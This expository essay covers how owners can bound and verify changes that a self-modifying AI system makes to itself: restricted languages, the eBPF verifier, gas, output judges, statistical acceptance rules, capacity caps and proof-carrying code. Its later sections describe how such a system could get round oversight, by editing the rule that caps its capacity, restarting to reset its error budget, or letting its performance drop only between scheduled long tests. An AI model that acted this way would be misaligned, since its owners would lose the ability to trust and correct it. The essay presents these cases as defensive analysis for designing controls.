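A time limit can keep a program from running forever, and so can the design of its programming language. In 1967 the computer scientists Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described such a language, called LOOP. Its programs store whole numbers in registers and use four kinds of instruction, which set a register to zero, add one to it, copy one register into another, or repeat a block of instructions the number of times stored in a register. The computer reads that number only once, before the loop starts, so nothing inside the loop can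 add repetitions. Every LOOP program therefore stops on every input.

The following program calculates 2 to the power of X:

```
Y = 0
Y = Y + 1
LOOP X
  Z = 0
  LOOP Y
    Z = Z + 1
    Z = Z + 1
  END
  Y = Z
END
```

The inner loop sets Z to twice the value of Y, and the outer loop repeats this X times. If X is 10, Y ends up as 1,024. The program has a *nesting depth* of 2 because one loop contains another.

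Ritchie, in *Program Structure and Computational Complexity*, a draft of his thesis, sets out to show that a suitably restricted language can link the complexity of a program to that of its computation. In LOOP, the link runs through nesting depth. Define a series of functions by

$$f_1(x)=2x,\qquad f_{d+1}(x)=\underbrace{f_d(f_d(\cdots f_d}_{x\ \text{times}}(1)\cdots)).$$

f₂(x) is 2 to the power of x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos. Every LOOP program of depth d ≥ 1 has a fixed number k such that its running time on inputs up to x is at most f_d applied k times to x. Anyone can find a suitable k from the program's text.

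The log-tidying routine needs only one loop, over the files, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of files. Exponential growth is possible at depth 2. A program of depth 3 can repeat the exponential calculation above, using each result as the next input. Starting from 1, four rounds give 65,536 and five give a number with 19,729 digits. The program is certain to stop, but only after at least that many steps. A guarantee of stopping is therefore of little practical use without a limit on depth and a reasonable k.

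Even a program that always stops can be impossible to judge. Here is the Goldbach program with a bounded loop, where n is the number of log files:

```python
def tidy(n):
    for k in range(4, n + 1, 2):
        if not is_sum_of_two_primes(k):
            delete_customer_database()
```

Every run of the program finishes, and the program obeys the folder rule for every n exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, a LOOP program can simulate any program p on an input x for n steps and then misbehave if p has halted. The LOOP program misbehaves for some n exactly when p halts on x. Therefore, no checker can decide for every LOOP program whether some input makes it misbehave. Running the program shows whether it misbehaves for a single n, but there are infinitely many values of n. If the owners set a maximum for n, a checker can at least try every allowed value.

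Weaker languages make more questions decidable. Ben-Amram and Hamilton (2019) study one with bounded loops in which the only arithmetic is addition and multiplication. Earlier work showed that a checker can decide exactly whether the running time of a program in this language grows polynomially, and Ben-Amram and Hamilton show how to calculate tight polynomial bounds. But the language has no subtraction, explicit constants or tests, so a program written in it cannot compare a file's age with thirty days. Analysts use the language as a simplified model of ordinary programs.

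### Blum's theorem on program size

Some programs that always stop can't be written in LOOP, including an interpreter for LOOP itself. If a LOOP program could take the text of any LOOP program and run it, we could write a second one that runs any given LOOP program on its own text and adds one to the result. If we ran this second program on its own text, it would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. So LOOP blocks the first way round a length limit, at least for a general interpreter, but it also rules out a useful tool.

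For tasks that LOOP can express, the program may have to be much longer. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that no computable function limits how much longer. Take any computable function f, for example f(n) = 2ⁿ, and write the following program e in an unrestricted language:

1. Reconstruct e's own text by Kleene's method, and let n be its length.
2. Given an input x, run every LOOP program of at most f(n) characters on x.
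3. Return one more than the largest result.

Program e always stops, because it runs finitely many programs that all stop. For every x, its result differs from that of every LOOP program of at most f(n) characters, so any LOOP program that computes the same function must be longer than f(n) characters. One such program contains all the shorter ones, runs them in turn, keeps the largest result and adds one. If e has 2,000 characters, the shortest LOOP version has more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ characters, a number with 603 digits.

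The program e has no practical use, and the theorem does not show that restricting the language lengthens programs for ordinary tasks in this way. A log-tidying routine is about as long with bounded loops as without them. But the theorem does mean that owners who combine a restricted language with a length limit cannot, in general, calculate how much they are giving up.

### The eBPF checker

Linux uses a restricted class of programs on a large scale in eBPF, a system that lets people run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. An error there could crash the whole machine, so a checker called the verifier examines each program before the kernel loads it. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, programs must always terminate, must not deadlock and must not read uninitialised memory, and network programs must stay within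 the packet they are processing. Accepted programs then run at full speed, without run-time checks that would slow them down.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the checker first examines the program's structure and looks for unreachable instructions. It then follows every path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction with ranges in place of particular values. If a register holds a number between 10 and 30 and the program branches on whether it is above 20, the checker follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It also records whether a register holds an ordinary number or a memory address.

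The number of paths can double with every branch, so the checker stops after examining a million instructions, counting an instruction again each time a path leads through it. Until version 5.2 of the kernel, the limit was about 128,000. Until version 5.3, the checker rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop if it can trace every iteration to the end. A loop of 100 iterations with 20 instructions and a few branches counts for a few thousand instructions toward the limit.

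The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that programs from users without special privileges may have at most 4,096 instructions. The kernel also limits successive branches, nested calls and the number of states that the checker stores for each instruction. An older change by the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov set that last limit at 64 for unprivileged programs. The kernel then rejected a malicious program in 0.4 seconds instead of 6.5. There are so many limits that, according to the documentation, developers can find out whether the checker will accept a program only by trying to load it.

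Some rejections are unnecessary. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into a space of 800 bytes. The first record takes up u bytes, where u can be anything from 0 to 800. The second starts at byte u and may take up the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it can never extend beyond byte 800:

$$u+(800-u)=800.$$

The checker keeps a separate range for each quantity and does not record how the quantities are related. It calculates that the second record starts between byte 0 and byte 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so it treats byte 1,600 as a possible end and rejects the program.

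Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from programming forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the programmer had made a mistake. In the other 44 the source code was correct, and developers solved the problem by changing the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the checker (12). The sample includes only recorded rejections, so it doesn't show what share of all safe programs the checker rejects.

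An AI system that writes for such a checker has to make the reasons its program is acceptable visible in the code. Zheng and colleagues gave three language models 75 rejected programs together with the checker's log. On the first attempt, the models each repaired between 0 and 28 programs. With a clearer account of where the checker no longer had the facts it needed, they each repaired between 8 and 38. None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

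The checker is itself a program, so it is sound only if its code is correct. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine at a hacking contest by exploiting an error in how the checker calculated the ranges of 32-bit values. The error led the checker to accept a program that could read and write kernel memory outside its bounds. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a more recent report, from a test version of Linux 6.19, in which the checker's recorded range for a value failed an internal consistency check. Such a failure shows that the checker tracked the range incorrectly, but not necessarily that it accepted an unsafe program.

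Making a checker accept more programs can introduce new errors. An experimental extension called BCF lets a program's author supply a proof when the checker's ranges are too coarse, as in the example with 800 bytes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000 lines of code that check these proofs. Some proof steps went unchecked, and forged proofs could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. The researchers wrote a replacement and proved it sound by computer, but that proof still assumes that the main checker generates the right condition to prove.

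Developers also get around the checker's limit by splitting a program into several. With a *tail call*, one eBPF program jumps to another, which the kernel has checked separately. eBPF Docs describe this as a popular method. It does not weaken memory safety, because each part is safe on its own. The kernel limits the number of jumps in a chain, but the total running time can still be many times what a single program could use.

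Even a sound eBPF checker guarantees only the properties in its specification. It can accept a network filter that cuts the machine off from the network by discarding every packet, because the filter terminates and stays within its memory.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs called smart contracts, accepts programs in a language with unrestricted loops. It controls running time by charging for every operation in units called *gas*. An addition costs 3 units, and storing a new value costs at least 20,000. Whoever starts a transaction sets the maximum gas it can use and pays for what it does use. If the gas runs out, the computers stop the program and undo all its changes, but they keep the fee.

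Undoing a stopped program's changes matters as much as limiting its running time. If the shop's owners stop an ordinary routine after ten minutes, the files it has already deleted stay deleted. Ethereum undoes every change made by a transaction that doesn't finish, but still charges the fee.

Pérez-Acle lists gas among the mechanisms that replace an unlimited requirement with a bounded one. Gas ensures that a run ends, but on its own it does not check even the bounded requirement. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO, using transactions that all stayed within their gas limits. The fund's contract sent out money before it reduced the recipient's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

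### Lists of acceptable programs

A checker doesn't have to understand a whole language if the owners need only certain kinds of program from it. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a checker is obliged to accept, O, from all those that it may safely accept, P. A set A of accepted programs meets both requirements if

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

A checker that always gives an answer can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A fits between the two. For example, the shop's owners could choose one template for deleting logs, with a gap for the number of days. Once they have proved that the template is safe for every whole number, the checker only has to compare a program's text with the template. It accepts infinitely many programs, all of them safe, but rejects every safe program written in a different form.

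Pérez-Acle's experiments with small finite models give a first idea of how many compliant programs such limits would reject. For the safety rule, a list of models without the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of models that publish nothing accepted 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. For the response requirement, however, a simple check that the model contains no cycles accepted all the compliant models and no others.

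These percentages count every possible model once, and the models that people write are not a random sample. The percentages decline because a model with more states is more likely to contain the forbidden operation somewhere, including in places that no run reaches. A better list could recover many of these models, because all of them are small enough to classify exactly.

### Components that halt and a judge for their output

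Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply a similar idea to the AI system itself. They propose building AI systems only from components and operations with proven halting and alignment properties, where alignment means that a system serves its intended goals.

Melo and colleagues define alignment using a *judge*, a function J(i, o) that returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. For a network with a fixed number of layers and inputs of L bits, a checker could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. This takes far too long for realistic inputs, so they suggest a filter. The system calculates its output, and if the judge returns false, the system instead returns a harmless substitute already known to be acceptable to the judge.

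The filter works for any model that halts, but only if the judge is correct and always halts, and every input has an acceptable output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The resulting guarantee can also be narrow. In one of their examples, a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1. The result is certain to be a valid probability, but it may still be wrong.

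For the shop, a judge could simply check each file path that the system is about to delete and block those outside the log folder. But if the system outputs a new program, the judge has to determine what that program will do. By Rice's theorem, no judge that always halts can do this correctly for every program. To block every unsafe program, such a judge would have to reject some safe ones too, as the eBPF checker does.

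Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed size, as in their network example, but false if inputs can have any length, as the bounded Goldbach program shows. They accept that halting alone does not make a system aligned.

An agent that keeps calling a model may never finish, and its outputs may add up to an unacceptable result even if the judge approves each one. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the system into one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which experts could examine individually. They suggest limiting the total number of steps to something like 2⁸⁰. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 38 million years, so an owner who wanted to check every step would need a far lower limit.

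They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing cost for time:

$$U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t),$$

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) eventually exceeds every possible reward. This gives the system a reason to stop. Unlike the counter, it does not force the system to stop, because a trained system may not pursue the utility function that its designers chose.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that such a check covers one finite system, which may then modify itself into a different one. The objection is sound if the system can rewrite its judge or its counter. It is weaker if the system may only recombine the approved components, because every successor then belongs to the same class. In that case, the owners must keep the judge, the counter and the list of permitted operations out of the system's reach.

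The limits compare as follows:

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Useful programs it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each update | The new text is short enough to read | What the code does, what data it runs, how updates combine | Anything that needs more text at once |
| Bounded loops with limited nesting (LOOP) | Every run stops within a time that follows from the text | Whether some input makes the program misbehave | General interpreters, open-ended searches, servers that run indefinitely |
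| eBPF rules | Termination and memory safety, if the checker has no relevant errors | Whether the program does what its owner wants | Safe programs with too many paths, or whose safety depends on relations between values |
| Gas | Every run ends, and one that exceeds its limit changes nothing but the fee | Everything the program does within the limit | Tasks that need more computation |
| List of programs without the forbidden operation | The operation never happens | All other behaviour | Every program that uses the operation safely (28.1% of safe three-state models, 52.7% of safe five-state models) |
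| Halting components with a judge | Every output has the judge's approval | Whether the judge is right, and what a series of outputs adds up to | Tasks without a time limit, and good outputs that the judge rejects |

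## Keeping a guarantee through a long series of changes

A system that rewrites itself every night submits hundreds of changes a year, and owners usually want a guarantee that covers all of them. Suppose that, each time, there is a 0.1% chance that the shop's checker accepts a change that breaks the specification. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad acceptance in 1,000 changes is

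$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

The 63% figure assumes that the checker's errors are independent. If they all came from one blind spot, they would tend to occur together. Most series would then contain no errors and a few would contain many, but the average would still be one bad acceptance per 1,000 changes. A sound checker avoids the problem because it never accepts a bad change. Checkers that rely on test scores are not sound, and their errors can persist because the system builds later versions on top of earlier ones.

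### Testing many changes on the same data

Self-modifying systems usually follow the rule of keeping a change if it raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how errors build up under this rule. In each round, a language model proposed one change to a smaller model's instructions, and the rule kept the change if the smaller model's score on 40 mathematics problems rose. A separate set of 120 problems, which the rule never used, showed whether the accepted changes had helped.

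When no real gain was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these, 72% to 100% brought no improvement on the separate problems, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points. With 40 problems, one lucky answer raises the score by 2.5 points, which can be enough for the rule to accept a useless change.

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test counts only the problems that exactly one of them solves. The test starts with a stake of 1 and always bets half of it on the new version, so the stake grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The system accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better than the old one, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however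 often anyone checks it.

This limits the chance of error to 5% for each change, but not for the series as a whole. A system that tested 1,000 useless changes this way could accept as many as 50 of them on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and relies on experiments to assess how whole runs behave.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole series. They divide a total error budget δ among the attempts, so that attempt number k may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most

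$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k=\delta .$$

With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the thousandth about one in 20 million. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below 5%, even in an endless series and even if the errors are related.

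Later attempts need stronger evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is enough to accept a real improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2 .$$

This test needs about 59,000 comparisons on the first attempt and 158,000 on the thousandth to have a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of two percentage points. Other tests may need fewer. The increase over a long series is modest, but every attempt needs valid new evidence, and ZayxShawn points out that a self-modifying agent rarely has a steady supply of fresh labelled data. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar shrinking budget and notes that such a rule may reject changes indefinitely.

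Errors can also accumulate even when every decision is correct. If a rule accepts any version that is at most half a point worse than the one before, twenty versions can lose ten points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction models, where this is known as *bio-creep*. Their own rule avoids it by requiring each version to be strictly better than the last.

### How much a family of predictors can fit

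Owners can reuse one set of test data for every change if they limit the *capacity* of the family of predictors the system can become. Capacity is a measure from statistical learning theory of how many different patterns such a family can fit.

A predictor here is a rule that gives each example one of two labels. The *VC dimension* of a family of rules, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the shop's system labels files "delete" or "keep" by age alone, using rules of the form "delete if the file is at least k days old". This family can give a single file either label, but it can't label any two files in every possible way. If the files are 10 and 20 days old, for example, no rule deletes the younger and keeps the older. The family's VC dimension is therefore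 1.

The family of rules "delete if the age is between a and b days" has a VC dimension of 2. Its rules can label two files of different ages in all four ways, but none can delete the youngest and oldest of three files while keeping the one between them.

Capacity matters because a family that can label 10,000 examples in every way contains a predictor that fits them perfectly even if the labels are random. A perfect score on those examples is then no evidence about new ones. More precisely, let R(h) be the true error rate of predictor h, and R̂(h) its error rate on n examples drawn at random. For a family G with a VC dimension of at most K, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

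$$|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } G .$$

The number c is a constant. If c is 1 and we ignore the logarithm, which is small here, then a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples give a margin of √(100/10,000), or 0.1. A measured error of 15% then means a true error between 5% and 25%. With a capacity of 10,000 and the same number of examples, the margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because every error rate already lies between 0 and 1.

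The bound covers all predictors in the family at once, so it holds for whichever one the system chooses, however many it has compared on the same data.

### The family that a system can reach

A self-modifying system can change the family itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an example of a system that labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. The polynomial's curve crosses zero at most d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The system may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its *utility*, its internal measure of how well it is doing. A higher degree never makes the best fit to existing data worse, so if the utility also includes a bonus for capacity, the system raises the degree every time and its capacity grows without limit.

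Wang and colleagues assume that the system makes a change only after proving that the change will immediately increase its own utility. Such proofs do not prevent the problem, because the utility depends on the limited data available.

Their main theorem concerns the *reachable family*, which contains every predictor in every family that the system could adopt under its own decision rule:

$$G_{\text{reach}}=\bigcup_{H\ \text{reachable}} H .$$

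The theorem is about the guarantee that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the reachable family is finite.

If the VC dimension of the reachable family is finite, the bound above applies to the whole family and hence to every version. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough to guarantee low error. Suppose the system gets 10,000 examples. The reachable family can label some set of 20,000 examples in every possible way. If the data are drawn uniformly from that set, the system sees at most half of it, and the remaining labels could be anything. For some labelling, the system's average error is therefore at least 25%, even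 though the family contains a perfect predictor.

Limiting the capacity of each version is not enough. Suppose each version of the shop's routine contains one fixed list of files to delete. A single list is a single predictor, so each version has a VC dimension of 0. But together the possible lists can label any set of files in every way, so the reachable family has infinite capacity. A system that tries one list after another until one scores perfectly has only fitted the test data. If the versions are polynomials instead and the owners cap the degree at 20, every version belongs to one family with finite capacity.

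Even when the theorem's condition holds, it gives a weaker guarantee than a behavioural one. It limits how often the predictor is wrong on data like the sample, so a routine that chooses the right files 99.9% of the time can still delete the customer database. The folder rule must hold on every run.

### A margin and a cap

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two parts. The owners fix a family G with a VC dimension of at most K before looking at the *validation data*, a set of examples kept separate from the training data. The initial version must belong to G. The system then replaces its predictor h_old, from the current family, with h_new, from a new family H_new, only if

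$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon+\tau)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{new}}\subseteq G .$$

Here R̂_V is the error rate on the validation data, τ is the smallest true improvement that the owners want, and ε is the margin from the earlier bound:

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The rule requires twice the margin because each of the two measurements may be wrong by up to ε. In the worst case, the new version is worse than it looks and the old one better:

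$$R(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon-\tau\le R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau .$$

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every accepted change in the series therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, however many changes the system tries. The chance of failure does not grow with the number of changes because the guarantee for every change depends on the same event, that the validation data represent the family well.

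With the earlier figures of a capacity of 100, 10,000 validation examples and τ set to 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.21 for the rule to accept a change. Starting from a measured error of 30%, the rule would accept at most one change, to a version with 9% or less, because the error could not fall by another 0.21 after that. With a million examples, the required drop is 0.03, which allows up to ten changes from the same starting point. With a capacity of 10,000 and 10,000 examples, the measured error would have to fall by more than 2, but it can never exceed 1, so the rule would reject every change.

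More generally, the rule can accept at most (R(h₀) − R*)/τ changes, where h₀ is the initial predictor and R* is the lowest error rate in the family. A limit of this kind is unavoidable when every change must reduce the error by a fixed minimum amount and the error cannot fall below zero.

### Changing data and over-sized networks

The bound assumes that the validation examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that later data come from the same one. But the shop's logs in December may look very different from those in June, and the system can affect its own data. If a new version compresses old logs, for example, the next version will work with different files. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* treats this as a central difficulty, because an accepted change alters the distribution on which the system is judged. Wang and colleagues accept that drifting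 or interactive data need other mathematical tools, and describe their results as a baseline.

A more common objection is that modern neural networks work well despite being far too large for such bounds. The language model GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. If its capacity is about that large, a margin of 0.1 requires 12.4 billion examples under the same simplification. Many networks trained on much less data relative to their size still do well on new examples.

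Wang and colleagues agree that worst-case bounds often fail to predict the success of large networks, and they attribute this to features of the training method and regularities in real data. But they argue that although a fixed large network may generalise well, a system that keeps enlarging itself on limited evidence may eventually leave the conditions that make this possible. Their theorem shows that no guarantee covers every distribution when extremely contrived ones are included, but it does not show that such a system will leave those conditions.

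Owners can also get a guarantee for a network of any size by freezing it and testing it on fresh examples, as Wu and colleagues do. The capacity of the family does not affect a test of one fixed network, so the cap is most useful when owners have to reuse the same data many times.

### Protecting the rule from the system

A system that benefits from a larger family would also benefit from a higher cap. If it can edit the code that enforces the rule, a single edit can end the guarantee for all later versions. The owners could add a second rule requiring approval for changes to the first, but the second would need protection too.

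Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to stop this regress: make the rule unchangeable, enforce it from outside the system, or accept a change to the rule only with evidence that the change keeps the reachable family under the same cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem. The last option allows the most change, but something still has to check the evidence.

In the design by Wu and colleagues, the protected part contains the evaluator, the access to the test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget. The record needs protection because restarting the system could otherwise reset the attempt counter to 1 and give the system a new 5% budget. After 100 such restarts, the chance of at least one bad acceptance could be as high as 99.4% if the errors are independent. Wu and colleagues therefore require the system to record how much of the budget each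 attempt uses before it receives any results, and to count interrupted attempts as well.

Protecting the evaluator also restricts what the system can improve. If the system finds a real flaw in the evaluator, it cannot correct the flaw under the existing rule. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator or to the goal it measures.

### Finite risk and endless progress

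Under the two-part rule, improvement on a fixed task eventually stops. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether total risk can stay finite while useful changes continue without end. Let δₙ be the probability that the checker accepts change number n if that change is unsafe, and uₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

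$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}u_n=\infty .$$

A constant δₙ of 0.1% violates the condition on risk, because the sum grows by one with every 1,000 changes. The probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on satisfy it, because they sum to about 0.64. Even if every change in an endless series is unsafe, a checker with these error probabilities has exactly a 50% chance of never accepting one, provided the errors are independent. The condition on useful changes rules out a checker that rejects everything.

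Scrivens first considers checkers that classify changes. Such a checker reduces each change to a few measurements and judges from these whether the change looks safe. He assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of measurements occurs only for safe ones. A stricter checker then rejects more of both. If the measurements follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier achieves

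$$u=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+1\big),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the owners tolerate a δ of 5%, the classifier accepts 26% of safe changes. At 0.1% it accepts 1.8%, and at one in a million only 0.0087%.

To keep the sum of a million risks at 1, the owners can allow one in a million each time. Out of a million safe changes, the classifier then accepts about 87. Dividing the risk unevenly does not help, because the extra acceptances from taking more risk on one change never make up for those lost on the others. Scrivens compares this with a proof-based check that accepts half of all safe changes:

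| Number of safe changes proposed | Accepted by the best classifier, total risk 1 | Accepted by a proof-based check at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

He also proves that if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, the classifier's expected number of useful acceptances stays finite forever. The proof uses the inequality

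$$u_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

with a constant C and an exponent β below 1. If δₙ is 1/n², for example, any β above one half makes uₙ shrink fast enough for its sum to be finite.

The theorem does not cover every way of keeping the total risk finite. Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n (ln n)²), the best classifier may meet both conditions. The answer to his question is therefore not a general "no", even for classifiers. The number of accepted changes can grow forever, but extremely slowly.

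### What the proof-based check accepts

The proof-based check starts from one version that has passed a full safety examination. In the main example, the system is a small neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The examination gives a safety margin m, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on a fixed list of journeys. It also requires a number L such that changing the parameters by a distance x moves the robot's path by at most Lx. The checker accepts a new version θ if it is close enough to the examined version θ₀:

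$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<r=\frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle on any of those journeys. In one experiment m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gave a radius r of about 0.0073. Measuring the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while a full examination took 410.

The figure of 500,000 depends on how large the changes are. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports that the proof-based check accepts about half of all random changes when a typical change to each parameter is 0.00033. Scrivens tested the classifiers on changes about thirty times larger. At that size, the proof-based check accepts fewer than one change in a million, so it would probably accept none of a million changes. The table therefore compares 87 changes of unspecified size with 500,000 very small ones.

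The conclusion that safety checks should rely on proof instead of classification also needs qualifying, because the distance check is also a classifier, a yes-or-no rule based on one measurement. The limit on classifiers does not apply to it because no unsafe version lies within the radius, so the assumption of overlap fails. A safety check depends on whether the available measurements can separate some safe changes from all unsafe ones. A proof is a reliable way to establish this, but a classifier restricted to the same small changes would have no unsafe ones to accept.

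To move further, the system can examine its latest version in full and draw a new radius around it. Scrivens calls this *ball chaining*. On a simulated robot arm without obstacles, the margin nearly doubled over ten rounds, from 2.88 to 5.61. In a typical run with obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the permitted changes shrank with it. Scrivens expects the margin to approach zero whenever the optimiser pushes towards the boundary of what is safe.

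In one of the five runs with obstacles, the check accepted 6 unsafe versions out of 400. A sound check would have accepted none, but these runs used an estimate of L, and an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. Scrivens has proved bounds on L for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but has not proved usable bounds for large language models.

He also tried chaining while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model passed all 42 safety tests when each test used ten prompts, but when each used fifty, it failed 20 of 49 and the final version did not pass. The guarantee for a series of changes can be no better than the test applied at each step.

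### A score that rises while performance falls

All these methods assume that the score measures what the owners want. Moser and colleagues, who proved that no checker can recognise every real improvement, also show how a series of updates can go wrong even when the checker makes no mistakes about the score.

In a small version of their construction, a system has six tasks, and the checker counts how many it solves within a time limit of T steps. The true score counts how many it solves with no limit. The initial version solves all six tasks correctly but takes slightly longer than T for each. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

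| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The timed score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The checker correctly accepts every update, because the timed score does rise. Larger test sets and stricter error budgets would not help, since they would only confirm the rise with more confidence. The construction doesn't need an adversary or a program that refers to itself, and a system that only looks for faster solutions could drift in this way.

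Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. If the longer limit covers the delay, the initial version scores 6 and the version after one update scores 5, so the loss becomes visible. The owners need to keep old versions for this comparison and be able to restore them.

Suppose the shop tests every version with a limit of one minute per task and every twentieth version with a limit of 100 minutes. Testing then takes up to six minutes per task and version on average, instead of one. Up to twenty harmful updates can accumulate before the owners notice, and a solution that takes 101 minutes still counts as a failure in both tests. A system that learns the schedule might also let its performance drop only between long tests. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast performance can fall when the system adapts to the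 re-testing.

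## Guarantees from proofs, restricted permissions and run-time monitoring

A long test finds a harmful update only after the system has used it for a while, but a behavioural guarantee has to exist before the first run. The theorems allow such a guarantee because owners rarely need a verdict on every program. By Pérez-Acle's *admission theorem*, a checker that always answers needs only a decidable set that contains every program it must accept and none that breaks the specification. The checker that compares programs with a template is one example.

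The theorem also covers a checker that may never reach a decision on some programs. Such a checker needs only a confirmable set of this kind. If the owners require the checker to accept every compliant program, the earlier impossibility results apply in full.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) proved in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that a checker can enforce a requirement before a program runs exactly when the requirement is decidable. "Stops within 100 steps" is decidable, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and a checker can try every such input. "Eventually stops" is undecidable, but a checker can still guarantee that every program it accepts will stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps. It then rejects slower programs that would also have stopped.

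The admission theorem gives no method for finding a suitable set. Pérez-Acle also warns that a machine may be able to generate a set of programs without being able to recognise its members. For example, the shop's AI system could start from an approved template and apply many small rewrites that each preserve safety. The result is safe, but a checker that sees only the final program might search for ever for the rewrites that produced it. If the system attaches a list of the rewrites, the checker only has to follow them.

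### Programs that arrive with a proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, in which a program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient needs only a small checker for such proofs.

Suppose the shop numbers the files in the log folder from 0 to n − 1 and keeps the numbers fixed while the routine runs. The command `delete(i)` is allowed only if 0 ≤ i < n. The AI system submits this program:

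```python
i = 0
while i < n:
    if age(i) > 30:
        delete(i)
    i = i + 1
```

With it comes an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of every round of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i. From the code and the invariant, the checker mechanically derives three statements that need proofs:

1. The invariant holds at the start: 0 ≤ 0.
2. Every deletion is allowed: if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
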